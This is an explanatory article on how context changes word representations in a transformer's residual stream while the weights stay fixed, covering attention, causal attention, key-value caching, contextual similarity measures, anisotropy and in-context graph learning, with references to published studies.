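# How context moves concepts in a transformer's residual stream while the weights stay fixed

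## What a transformer stores and what it computes anew for each text

Most of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and successive layers of the network revise this vector. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream.

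A transformer's weights are the numbers it learns in training, often billions of them. In an ordinary model they stay the same whatever text it is given, though a few designs adjust their weights, or a state that acts like weights, while processing text. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the current text. The residual stream consists of activations, so it differs from one text to the next.

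That difference lets a model pick up a made-up word or a new rule in the middle of a conversation and apply it a moment later, without any change to its weights. This is usually called in-context learning. The context is all the text the model can read at a given moment, including earlier turns of a chat. Part of the explanation is geometric. In a trained model, words with related meanings tend to have vectors that lie close together. A context can shift those vectors, and sometimes it rearranges them. It is harder to establish whether the model's answers then depend on the new arrangement, and this requires separate experiments.

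### One token's path from lookup to prediction

We can follow the last token of the text "The capital of France is" through a decoder-only transformer, the common design in which a single stack of layers processes the text and predicts what comes next.

The model begins by looking up the row for "is" in its embedding table, which has one row for every token in its vocabulary. This row is the token's starting vector, and it is the same in every text. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, course notes on transformer notation, write the table as a matrix $W_E$ and the starting vector as one of its rows. The vector has 2,560 numbers in Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google. Small research models use a few hundred, and the largest models use tens of thousands.

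That row contains no information about where the token stands in the text. Older models such as GPT-2 add a second vector for the position. Many current models supply position inside the attention step, using rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of numbers in a vector by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares two rotated vectors, the result depends on how far apart the tokens are, so a comparison can favour, say, the token three places back. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes out this method together with the rest of a modern transformer.

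Next comes attention, the step that brings in information from other positions. A layer has several attention heads working side by side. Each head has four weight matrices, and it uses three of them to turn residual-stream vectors into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = \bar{x}_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = \bar{x}_j W_K, \qquad v_j = \bar{x}_j W_V$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the vector at position $i$ after a rescaling step described below, and the rotation for position acts on queries and keys only. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including it, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

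$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}$$

These attention weights are activations, despite the name. The head then takes the average of the values under those weights and passes it through the fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, which turns the result back into a vector of the stream's full width:

$$\text{head output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

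If a head's matrices make the query at "is" line up with the key at "France", the head copies a transformed part of the stream's vector at "France" into the stream at "is". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the query and key matrices determine which positions the information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine which part of it moves and in what form. A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions (256 in Gemma 3-4B), so it carries only a small part of a much wider vector.

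After attention, the MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, so context can enter a word's vector only through attention. The MLP layer can then process that context extensively. It expands the vector with one matrix, often to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down with a second matrix. Loftus and colleagues describe the first matrix as a set of pattern detectors, each of which controls how strongly the second matrix adds a particular vector to the stream.

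The model runs attention and an MLP in each layer, and Gemma 3-4B has 34 layers. At the end, it multiplies the last position's vector by another stored matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities, and "Paris" has the highest if the model predicts correctly. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

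Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. At best, this model can learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Without layers to bring in information from earlier tokens, it would give the same prediction after "is" in every sentence.

### Why later layers can read what earlier layers wrote

Each layer adds its results to the vector that was already there. If $x^{(l)}$ is the vector at one position when layer $l$ begins, then

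$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The attention output here is the sum over all the layer's heads. In most modern transformers, this output is added to the vector before the MLP step, and both steps receive a normalised copy of the vector. The usual normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a stored scale. Each step's input therefore depends on the vector's direction but not its length.

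Elhage and colleagues, most of them then at the AI company Anthropic, built their framework on this equation and made "residual stream" a standard term for the running sum. Each layer adds to the vector without overwriting it, so the final vector is the original embedding plus everything that every attention head and MLP layer has added at that position.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a later layer can read what an earlier one wrote without the layers in between having to copy it. Suppose layer 3 adds the vector $5u$, where $u$ has length one, and the embedding and all other layers add nothing along $u$. If layer 20 computes the dot product of the stream with $u$, it gets 5, up to the rescaling. If each layer instead replaced the vector with a new one, all sixteen layers in between would have to learn to copy this information. What a layer writes stays in the stream until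 another layer cancels it by adding the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

They also pointed out that the stream must be crowded. In a 50-layer model of typical proportions, the MLP neurons in the first 25 layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. The neurons can't all have directions $u$ that are orthogonal to one another, so a layer that reads along one direction will also pick up some of what other layers wrote along neighbouring ones.

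The 2021 paper analysed only toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. The residual stream is still a sum in models of any size, because the addition is part of the architecture, but the meaning of the individual terms in a large model remains uncertain.

Some designs from 2025 and 2026 change how the residual stream sums layer outputs. Hyper-connections give each token several parallel streams, typically four, and mix them at every layer. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to keep this mixing stable in large models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a released model of 1.6 trillion parameters that uses that method. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that instead feeds each layer a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs. The weights depend on the input, whereas the ordinary stream counts every earlier output equally.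 Context still acts through activations in both designs, but it is no longer obvious what "the vector at this token" refers to. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) cautions that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

### Two arrangements that share a name

People use the phrase "learned geometry" for two things that differ in an important way.

The embedding table is stored in the model's file, so anyone with the file can compute the distance between two of its rows, such as those for "cat" and "dog", without running the model. These distances are the same for every text.

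The model computes the vectors deeper in the network anew for each text. The vector for "cat" at layer 20, for example, isn't stored in any file and exists only when the model runs on a text containing "cat". The arrangement of these vectors is still fairly regular across ordinary texts, because the same weights produce them from similar material. The weights contain this usual arrangement roughly the way a formula contains its table of values.

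From here on, "learned geometry" means the arrangement of concepts that the trained weights produce when the context contains nothing unusual about them. "Contextual geometry" means the arrangement of the same concepts under a particular context, for instance after a user has said that cats are a kind of furniture.

A transformer computes a word's deep-layer vector only when it processes a text, so a researcher measuring the learned geometry has to decide which texts count as ordinary. Researchers commonly average the word's vectors from many unremarkable sentences to get a centroid. A different set of sentences gives a somewhat different centroid. Prompting with the single word "cat" doesn't avoid the choice, because that prompt is also a context, and a rather odd one. So a concept's "usual place", from which researchers measure how far a context moves it, is an average over contexts they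 chose.

The individual numbers in a model's vectors mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues note that, setting normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. Entry 17 of a vector would then hold something else, but the distances and angles between vectors would stay the same, which makes them better candidates for carrying meaning.

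Much of the research on these vectors also assumes that concepts correspond to directions. A concept direction is one along which vectors differ depending on whether the concept is present. The simplest way to find one for, say, the past tense is to average the vectors from many past-tense sentences and subtract the average of those from matching present-tense sentences. The dot product of a new vector with this difference should then measure how strongly the past tense is present.

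The idea that the stream represents concepts as directions is a reasonable working hypothesis. Layers read the stream through linear maps, so a later layer can read anything that lies along a direction in a single step. There is also some early evidence from models slightly larger than the two-layer ones Elhage and colleagues studied. In these, they often found attention heads that copied a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. Those heads seem to move properties of a word without moving the whole word.

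There are also substantial doubts about reading concepts along single directions. Because the residual stream is crowded, directions overlap, and a reading along one can respond to a different concept nearby. Some concepts probably need more than one dimension, such as the hour of the day, which is cyclical and so doesn't fit on a line. The most important problem for questions about context is that a direction found in one set of texts may work badly in another. The concept may have moved, or the direction may always have been a poor fit that happened to work on the original sentences, and we can't tell which from the failed reading alone.

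### Three senses of "moving"

Claims that a context "moves" a word can mean quite different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The vector for one mention of a word starts as a row of the embedding table, and every layer adds something to it. This happens to every token in every text. A chart of a word's vector changing across twenty layers may therefore show nothing about the effect of context unless it comes with a second chart for the same word in a different text.

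The same word can also have different vectors at the same layer when the text, or the word's position in it, changes. "Moving" is a figure of speech here, because the model computes the two vectors separately. In a model with rotary position embedding, the two vectors start out identical because both are the same row of the embedding table, and any difference between them arises from the first attention step onward.

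Finally, the distances among several words can change. To establish this, a researcher needs vectors for all the words in both contexts and has to compare the distances within each set. It is a stronger claim than the previous one and does not follow from it. Suppose a context adds the same vector $c$ to every word. Each word is now somewhere else, yet

$$(x_a + c) - (x_b + c) = x_a - x_b$$

and every distance is what it was before. A heading that marks a whole document as a legal contract might do something close to this, pushing all the words the same way and leaving their arrangement intact. Only a change in the distances themselves amounts to a new geometry.

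### Why a later sentence cannot revise an earlier word

The attention formula above sums only over positions $j \le i$. Researchers call this causal attention. The vector at position $i$ initially depends only on token $i$, and each layer computes the next vector at that position from vectors at positions up to $i$. At every layer, the vector at position $i$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $i$, so later tokens cannot change it.

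Suppose a user writes "Rex is asleep by the door. Rex is my uncle. Should I wake Rex?" A human reader who pictured a dog goes back and replaces it with a man. The model's vectors for the first "Rex" cannot change in that way at any layer. The vectors for the second "Rex" don't contain the correction either, because that mention comes before "uncle". The information enters the stream at "uncle", and the third "Rex" is the first mention of the name that can draw on it. The model can still answer sensibly, since every position after the correction can attend to the correction and the older mentions. But the vectors for the older mentions remain unchanged, and a head at a later position may still copy from them.

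*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) examines how to represent a whole sentence as a vector, and compares "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The vectors for the first three words are identical in the two sentences because those words cannot attend to the words after them, so averaging over all the words makes the sentences look more alike than they are. Springer, Kotha and colleagues fed the model each sentence twice and took the vectors from the second copy, where "She loves summer" can attend to the ending in the first copy.

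They tested the idea on the open model Mistral-7B with sentences that share an opening but end differently. They gave the model each sentence twice and averaged the vectors of the opening words in the second copy. This average was usually closer to that of a sentence with a paraphrased ending than to that of one with an unrelated ending. Since the openings were identical, the difference can only have come from the endings in the first copy. On a standard collection of embedding tasks, the repeated version beat the ordinary one by more than 9 per cent without further training. Repeating the text is also a clear example of how one word can have two vectors within the same text.

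The same limit affects chat models' answers. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven commercial models inputs containing two consecutive copies of a prompt and compared the answers with those for a single copy. With step-by-step reasoning off, repetition was significantly better in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worse in none. The largest effects came from tasks built to expose the problem. In one, the prompt lists fifty names and then asks for the twenty-fifth; repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33 to 97.33 per cent. With a single copy, the model computes the vectors for all the names before it reaches the question, but when the prompt is repeated, the names in the second copy can attend to the question in the first.

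To test whether the extra length alone explained the gain, the three authors also padded prompts with full stops to the same length, and the gain disappeared. The gains on multiple-choice tests were larger when the answer options came before the question, as expected with causal attention. Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step (five wins, one loss and 22 ties), plausibly because reasoning often begins by restating the request, which already creates a second copy.

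Still, this evidence is behavioural and comes from models that are now old, and causal attention may not account for all of it. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports that on tasks where a model labels each token, performance kept rising with a third copy of the text and beyond, even though one repetition already gives every token access to the whole text. The paper suggests that each further copy gives the model more computation per token. If so, some of the benefit of the first repetition may also come from the extra computation.

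### What a chat keeps, and when the effect ends

Because later text never changes earlier vectors, a model doesn't need to recompute them for each new token. The software saves the keys and values of every past token at every layer in a key-value cache, and reads them back when a new token attends to them. For Gemma 3-4B, Qasim and colleagues put the size of this cache at about 136 kilobytes per token, and a twenty-turn chat fills more than 100 megabytes.

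The cache is a memory in the everyday sense, but the text and the weights determine everything in it. The model computes each key and value by applying fixed matrices to a residual-stream vector. Qasim and colleagues removed the cache from six models of up to 4 billion parameters, recomputed everything at each step, and got the same 30 tokens of output as with the cache every time. The equations already imply that result, so the experiment mostly confirms that real software follows them. To handle very long contexts, some designs keep a lossier record. DeepSeek-V4 compresses groups of past tokens into shared entries, which, together with other savings, reduces its cache at a million tokens to a tenth of its predecessor's size.

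Commercial services also keep caches between requests. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the company stores the keys and values of a prompt's beginning and can reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. One changed word ends the match from that point on. This rule follows from causal attention, because an identical beginning has identical vectors whatever comes after it, while a changed word can change the vector of every later token. The stored entries eventually expire, with a guaranteed minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours on current models. The service then has to process the text again, which takes time and money but gives the model the same information.

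A context therefore affects the model only while it is present. A new chat starts with the same weights and none of the old keys and values. If a user spent an hour yesterday teaching the model that Rex is an uncle, the network in a new chat without that text is the same as it was before the lesson.

Text dropped from the context can still affect what the model computes. If a program drops the first half of a long chat to save space, the model's replies in the second half may repeat what the first half established. If the program deletes the old cache entries but keeps the newer ones, the newer keys and values can also carry traces of the dropped text, because the model computed them while that text was still in context. Only recomputing the remaining text from scratch removes these traces.

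Products with a "memory" feature carry information from one chat to another by putting text back into the model's context, without changing its weights. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". OpenAI's newer help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps among the possible sources. According to the same page, the product looks for this material only when it is likely to improve a response. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, is more explicit about the mechanism. Every session begins with a fresh context window, the program loads the user's instruction files and the agent's own saved notes at the start, and Claude treats both "as context, not enforced configuration".

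A saved note about Rex therefore works just as the original sentence did. The model turns it into tokens and computes vectors for them, and later positions attend to those vectors. The note may work better than the original sentence because it comes before every mention of Rex in the new chat, including the first. In ChatGPT, deleting the chat in which a user mentioned something does not necessarily delete the saved memory made from it. A conversation can change the weights only through training. OpenAI may use personal chats to improve its models if the user's settings allow it, and this could change the weights of a later model for everyone who uses it.

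## How one sentence changes the vector of an ambiguous word

The word "bank" has one row in a model's embedding table, although it can mean the edge of a river or a business that lends money. A made-up two-dimensional example shows how a single attention head can give these two uses different vectors. The first axis represents "river" and the second "money", and the embeddings are bank (1, 1), river (2, 0) and loan (0, 2).

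The head puts 0.75 of its attention on the context word and 0.25 on "bank" itself, and it copies vectors unchanged. The context word has to come first, as in "river bank", because a later word can't affect the vector. The head's output at "bank" is

$$0.75\,(2,0) + 0.25\,(1,1) = (1.75,\ 0.25)$$

and the model adds it to the vector that was already there:

$$(1,1) + (1.75,\ 0.25) = (2.75,\ 1.25)$$

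With "loan" in place of "river", the same steps give (1.25, 2.75). Researchers usually compare such vectors by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Before the attention step, the two uses of "bank" had the same vector, so their cosine was 1. Afterwards the cosine is 6.875/9.125, or about 0.75, an angle of 41 degrees. No weight has changed, and the embedding table still has (1, 1) for "bank".

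The example leaves out the learned query, key, value and output matrices, the layer's other heads, normalisation and, perhaps most importantly, the MLP layer. The head above can only make "bank" more like "river", but a river bank is not a kind of river. An MLP layer could respond to the combination of "bank" and "river" by adding information about sloping ground at the water's edge, which neither embedding contains.

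### Heads that look back at the clue

The weight of 0.75 is realistic for at least one head. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested the Pythia series of open models on sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", in which the word before the noun determines the noun's meaning. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, one head in layer 3 directed an average of 0.76 of its attention from the noun to that word.

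This head depended on the clue's position. When Rivière and Trott inserted a filler phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of", the token just before the noun. A second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the clue despite such changes, including some that did so whether the clue was a noun or a verb.

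To test whether these heads matter, the two researchers disabled them by setting their query and key matrices to zero. They scored each model by how well the distances between a noun's two vectors predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. In the small model, disabling the two heads lowered the score by about 21 percentage points more, as a share of the intact score, than disabling two others in the same layer. In the larger model, disabling six heads had only a tiny effect, and none in the layer with the best score, probably because other heads do the same job there. The clearest causal evidence therefore comes from the small model, which separates the senses poorly. Its distances explained 15 per cent of the variance in human ratings, against 52 per cent for the larger one.

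### How much of a word's vector depends on context

The classic measurements are from 2019. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared GPT-2 with BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions, and ELMo, an older recurrent network. Ethayarajh took words that appeared in at least five different contexts, collected their vectors at every layer and defined a word's self-similarity as the average cosine between its vectors:

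$$\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_j,\, x^{(\ell)}_k\big)$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}_j$ is the word's vector at layer $\ell$ in the $j$-th of $n$ contexts. A self-similarity of 1 means that context doesn't change the vector's direction. In the "bank" example, it fell from 1 to 0.75.

In all three models, self-similarity generally fell with depth, after a correction described below. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among the most variable, and Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts matters more than the number of its meanings. These models do not simply pick one of a few stored senses for each word. In GPT-2, the vector at "the" may also vary because it has to help predict the next word, which could be almost any noun.

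Ethayarajh also measured how well one fixed vector could replace all of a word's vectors. He calculated the share of their variance along their first principal component, the single direction that accounts for the most variation. After subtracting the share that one direction explains for randomly chosen words, the average was below 5 per cent in every layer of every model. Without the subtraction, it was around 30 per cent in most layers of GPT-2.

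A word's vectors in different sentences still have a fair amount in common. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify a token from its vector. The probes performed very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. The researchers also found that the vectors of sentences sharing many words tended to be too similar at every depth, even when the sentences' meanings differed.

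Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) treat a word's vector as the sum of an average over a corpus and a part supplied by the current context (*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*). They could predict how the average vectors change from layer to layer using only the model's weights, including its embeddings, and each head's average attention between pairs of tokens. This worked in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B.

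They then replaced every head's output in Pythia models with such an average. Early in training, this left the models' prediction error on real text unchanged, so their attention was not yet using the particular context to improve predictions. Later in training, the replacement raised the error. A model therefore learns during training to give "bank" a vector that fits its sentence.

Ethayarajh also found that the vectors of words in the same sentence became more alike in ELMo, but in GPT-2 they were no more alike than those of words drawn at random. The GPT-2 result goes against the toy example, because these vectors should become more alike if attention mainly blends neighbouring words. GPT-2's heads and MLP layers therefore add more to the vector at "bank" than a copy of the words nearby.

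### The narrow cone

Raw cosines between a model's vectors can be misleading. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found that pairs of randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, and close to 1 in the last layer. The vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property called anisotropy.

The "bank" example shows how this inflates similarity. Suppose every vector in the model has a third coordinate of 10. The two uses of "bank" become (2.75, 1.25, 10) and (1.25, 2.75, 10). The distance between them is unchanged, but their cosine rises from 0.75 to 0.98. If the average vector over a large body of text is (0, 0, 10), subtracting it from both restores the cosine of 0.75. This subtraction, called mean-centring, removes what all the vectors share without changing the distances between them.

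*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations for the cone. One attributes it to the training objective. Each training step moves the vector of the correct next token towards the model's current state and pushes all other token vectors away from it. Rare tokens are almost always among those pushed away, so they drift in a common direction. Other work suggests that self-attention produces the cone by itself. Bernas and colleagues propose that training amplifies a few directions in which the activations already vary, and they found unusually large training updates along such directions. They also caution against treating the cone as purely a defect, since concentrating on few dimensions may help a model generalise.

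Part of the problem closely resembles the made-up third coordinate. Adler and colleagues cite earlier findings that a few entries of the vectors can be enormous and nearly the same in every context. These entries dominate cosines but contribute little to behaviour, so the researchers centre their vectors before computing any measure.

Such corrections can greatly reduce the cosines between vectors. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, used a transformer to turn papers into vectors and found a median cosine of 0.833 between arbitrary pairs of papers. Subtracting the mean, removing the strongest remaining direction and rescaling each dimension lowered the median to −0.010. However, a typical value near zero is weak evidence that a correction worked, because centred vectors add up to zero and so can't all point the same way. A correction works only if papers on related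 subjects still have closer vectors than unrelated papers do.

The choice of mean matters too. Subtracting the average of just the two "bank" vectors, (2, 2), gives (0.75, −0.75) and (−0.75, 0.75), which have a cosine of −1. Any two different vectors become exactly opposite when their own average is subtracted, so a sensible mean has to come from a much broader set of words and texts.

Centring also doesn't correct unequal spread. If the vectors vary a hundred times more along one dimension than along the others, that dimension will still dominate after the mean is subtracted. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore reports IsoScore alongside average cosine. IsoScore measures how evenly the vectors use the available dimensions, and subtracting the mean does not change it.

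Ethayarajh's own correction left the vectors unchanged and subtracted the average cosine of random pairs from each word's self-similarity. This makes sense when the cone is moderately wide, because a self-similarity of 0.95 means little variation if random words have a cosine of 0, but a great deal if they have a cosine of 0.99. It doesn't work in GPT-2's last layer. Self-similarity can't exceed 1, so if random pairs already have a cosine of 0.99, the corrected value can't exceed 0.01, even if a word's vector is the same in every context. Ethayarajh described the last layer's vectors as almost maximally context-specific, but at least some of that is an artefact of the subtraction.

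### Where in the network the senses separate

Later studies that focused on ambiguous words found that newer models separate the meanings in much earlier layers. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested 21 models on homonyms, words with unrelated meanings. Using ten sentences per meaning, they measured how much more similar a homonym's vectors were within one meaning than across the two, after subtracting baselines from random words. They used angles because cosines near 1 compress differences. A drop in cosine from 0.99 to 0.95 is a turn of ten degrees, while the same drop from 0.50 is less than three.

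Even two sentences about river banks give "bank" different vectors, so a large distance between its vectors in a river sentence and a money sentence proves little unless it is compared with the distance between its vectors in two river sentences. The table gives the layer at which English senses were furthest apart in five of the models Ma and colleagues tested.

| Model | Best layer | Separation (degrees) |
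|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 32 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 14.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (reads both ways) | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |

In the Llama and Qwen models, separation rose quickly, peaked in the first 40 per cent of the layers and then declined. Similarly, according to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama-2. But word meaning clearly does not peak at the same layer in every model, and larger models did not reliably do better. DeBERTa did best, though it has about a twentieth of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, probably largely because it can use words on both sides of the homonym.

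Some evidence also suggests that attention does much to separate an ambiguous word's senses. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation with a few features from a large set. It found that features from attention outputs distinguished a word's senses markedly better than features from MLP outputs or the residual stream.

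A model may still distinguish two uses of a word when their vectors move closer together in later layers. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured both vectors and next-token predictions in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen, the median cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between two uses of a word rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42 in late ones. The predictions computed from these vectors grew steadily further apart all the way to the end.

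They also used activation patching to test whether the vectors affect the output. They moved a vector from one sentence into the other and let the model finish its computation. After a swap in an early layer, 23 to 34 per cent of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the vector came from. The figure was 66 to 79 per cent for middle layers and at least 95 per cent for late ones. The late result is close to inevitable if the model predicts from the swapped position, because the last vector there determines the prediction. The middle-layer result is more informative because much of the network still has to run after the swap.

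Some of the sentence pairs in the patching experiment have a serious problem. One pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". With causal attention, the vectors at "bank" are identical at every layer, so swapping them changes nothing, and any effect must come from another position. In other pairs, such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", the vectors differ, but only because of the words before "bank", which have little to do with rivers or money. Scott and colleagues ran a control with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found smaller distances. That control keeps the same words, so it can't rule out an effect of different openings. The late decline is still credible because Ma and colleagues saw it with a better comparison, but the patching percentages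 are weak evidence about word senses.

### Does one context move every word the same way?

An ambiguous word is a special case, since most words keep roughly the same meaning from one sentence to the next. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, a study from July 2026, treat a context as an operation that can apply to any word. They used 23 base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept: *w*.", where *w* is the word. Five other prompts directed attention to its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, feelings or general knowledge, as in "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of *w*." The effect of a prompt $\tau$ on a word is the difference from the neutral prompt $\tau_0$:

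$$\phi(w, \tau) = r(w, \tau) - r(w, \tau_0)$$

where $r$ is the word's vector at a chosen layer. With about 1,000 words, each prompt gives about 1,000 such displacements, and one can ask whether they point the same way.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that they do not. In four models and at three depths, the first principal component of the displacements explained only 7 to 15 per cent of their variance. But principal component analysis subtracts the average displacement first, so these percentages describe variation around the average and do not measure how large the shared part is.

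Their other measure, the mean squared angle between a displacement and the average direction, is more useful here. It was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or typical angles of about 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost 90 degrees apart. A displacement at 45 degrees to the average direction has half of its squared length along that direction and half perpendicular to it. So the same context moves different words in partly similar ways.

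Shifting every word's vector identically leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the words move relative to one another only if their shifts differ. This also limits steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Adding one fixed vector can imitate the part of a context's effect that all the words share, but not the part specific to each word.

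Some of the shared movement may have little to do with meaning. In the neutral prompt the word follows a colon, while in the others it follows "of", "involving", "by" or "about". The prompts also differ in length. A second neutral prompt with different wording would have shown how much movement comes from such details alone.

The word-specific part is correlated with properties of the word's meaning. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, with rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32 in the four models. The displacements of concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than those of abstract words (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest and leave most of the variation between words unexplained.

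Hu and colleagues also tested whether one model's displacements could predict another's. They hid a fifth of the words from the target model's data. For each hidden word, they used Qwen2.5-7B to find other words that moved similarly, then averaged those words' displacements in the target model, weighting the most similar words most heavily. The predictions for Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B were consistently better than predictions made with the averaging weights shuffled. This held for the displacements' length and for their direction after subtracting the shared average. To some extent, then, words that a context moves similarly in one model also move similarly in models from other companies, even though the individual numbers in the models' vectors are not comparable.

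More capable models agreed more closely with Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest in the set. Across 16 models, one measure of agreement correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only at 0.31 with model size. Five of the 16 are smaller versions of Qwen2.5, so similarities within that family may have influenced both correlations. Hu and colleagues compared only the vectors and did not test whether the models' answers depended on the displacements.

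## Sixteen unrelated words that come to form a grid

A long context can arrange ordinary words in a pattern unrelated to their meanings. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed sixteen common words, among them "apple", "sand", "math" and "opera", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. A program then walked randomly over the grid, moving one square up, down, left or right at each step, and listed up to 1,400 of the words it visited, in a sequence such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The researchers gave this list, but not the grid, to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

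To see how the model arranged the words at a given point in the walk, they averaged each word's layer-26 vectors over the last 50 tokens and ran PCA on the sixteen averages. A walk can easily miss a word in 50 steps, so they used sixteen walks over the same grid, one starting from each word. Early on, a plot of the first two principal components shows no grid, but later the sixteen points form a slightly distorted one, with each word beside its neighbours. The distances among the words have changed, so this is a new geometry in the strict sense. It can't have come from the learned geometry, because the words' places on the grid were random.

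The words can also form a ring or a honeycomb of hexagons. For the ring, Park and colleagues listed random pairs of neighbouring words instead of a continuous walk. "Apple" and "orange" are close together in layer 6, presumably because both are fruit, but by layer 26 they are on opposite sides of the ring, matching their positions in the context. Similar pictures appeared in a smaller Llama model, a chat-tuned one and two of Google's Gemma models. Words that already have a strong order, such as the days of the week, are harder to rearrange through context.

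### How accuracy and distance change along the walk

The program chooses each step at random, so no model can predict which neighbour comes next. Park and colleagues therefore measured "rule-following accuracy", the total probability the model gives to all valid next words. If the current word is "apple", in a corner next to "bird" and "house", a model that gives those two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 scores 0.8. Spreading probability evenly over the sixteen words would score about 0.19 on average. Arditi repeated the experiment in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), and accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly a thousand words.

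A plot of two principal components leaves out most of a 4,096-dimensional space, so Park and colleagues also measured the arrangement directly. Dirichlet energy is the summed squared distance between the vectors of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the centroid of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The sum counts every pair of neighbours twice. Low energy means neighbours are close together, but the energy would also be low if all sixteen vectors collapsed onto one point. The plots rule out a complete collapse. Park and colleagues also repeated the measurement after centring the vectors and dividing by their spread, and got similar but noisier curves.

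In every model they tested, the energy fell as the walk went on and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They took this to mean that the model works out the structure first and then uses it to predict. They also proved that if vectors minimise the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components match the coordinates mathematicians use to draw a graph on a flat page. In Llama, the match was close for the grid (cosines of about 0.95) and the ring (0.93 to 0.94), but weaker for the honeycomb (about 0.75).

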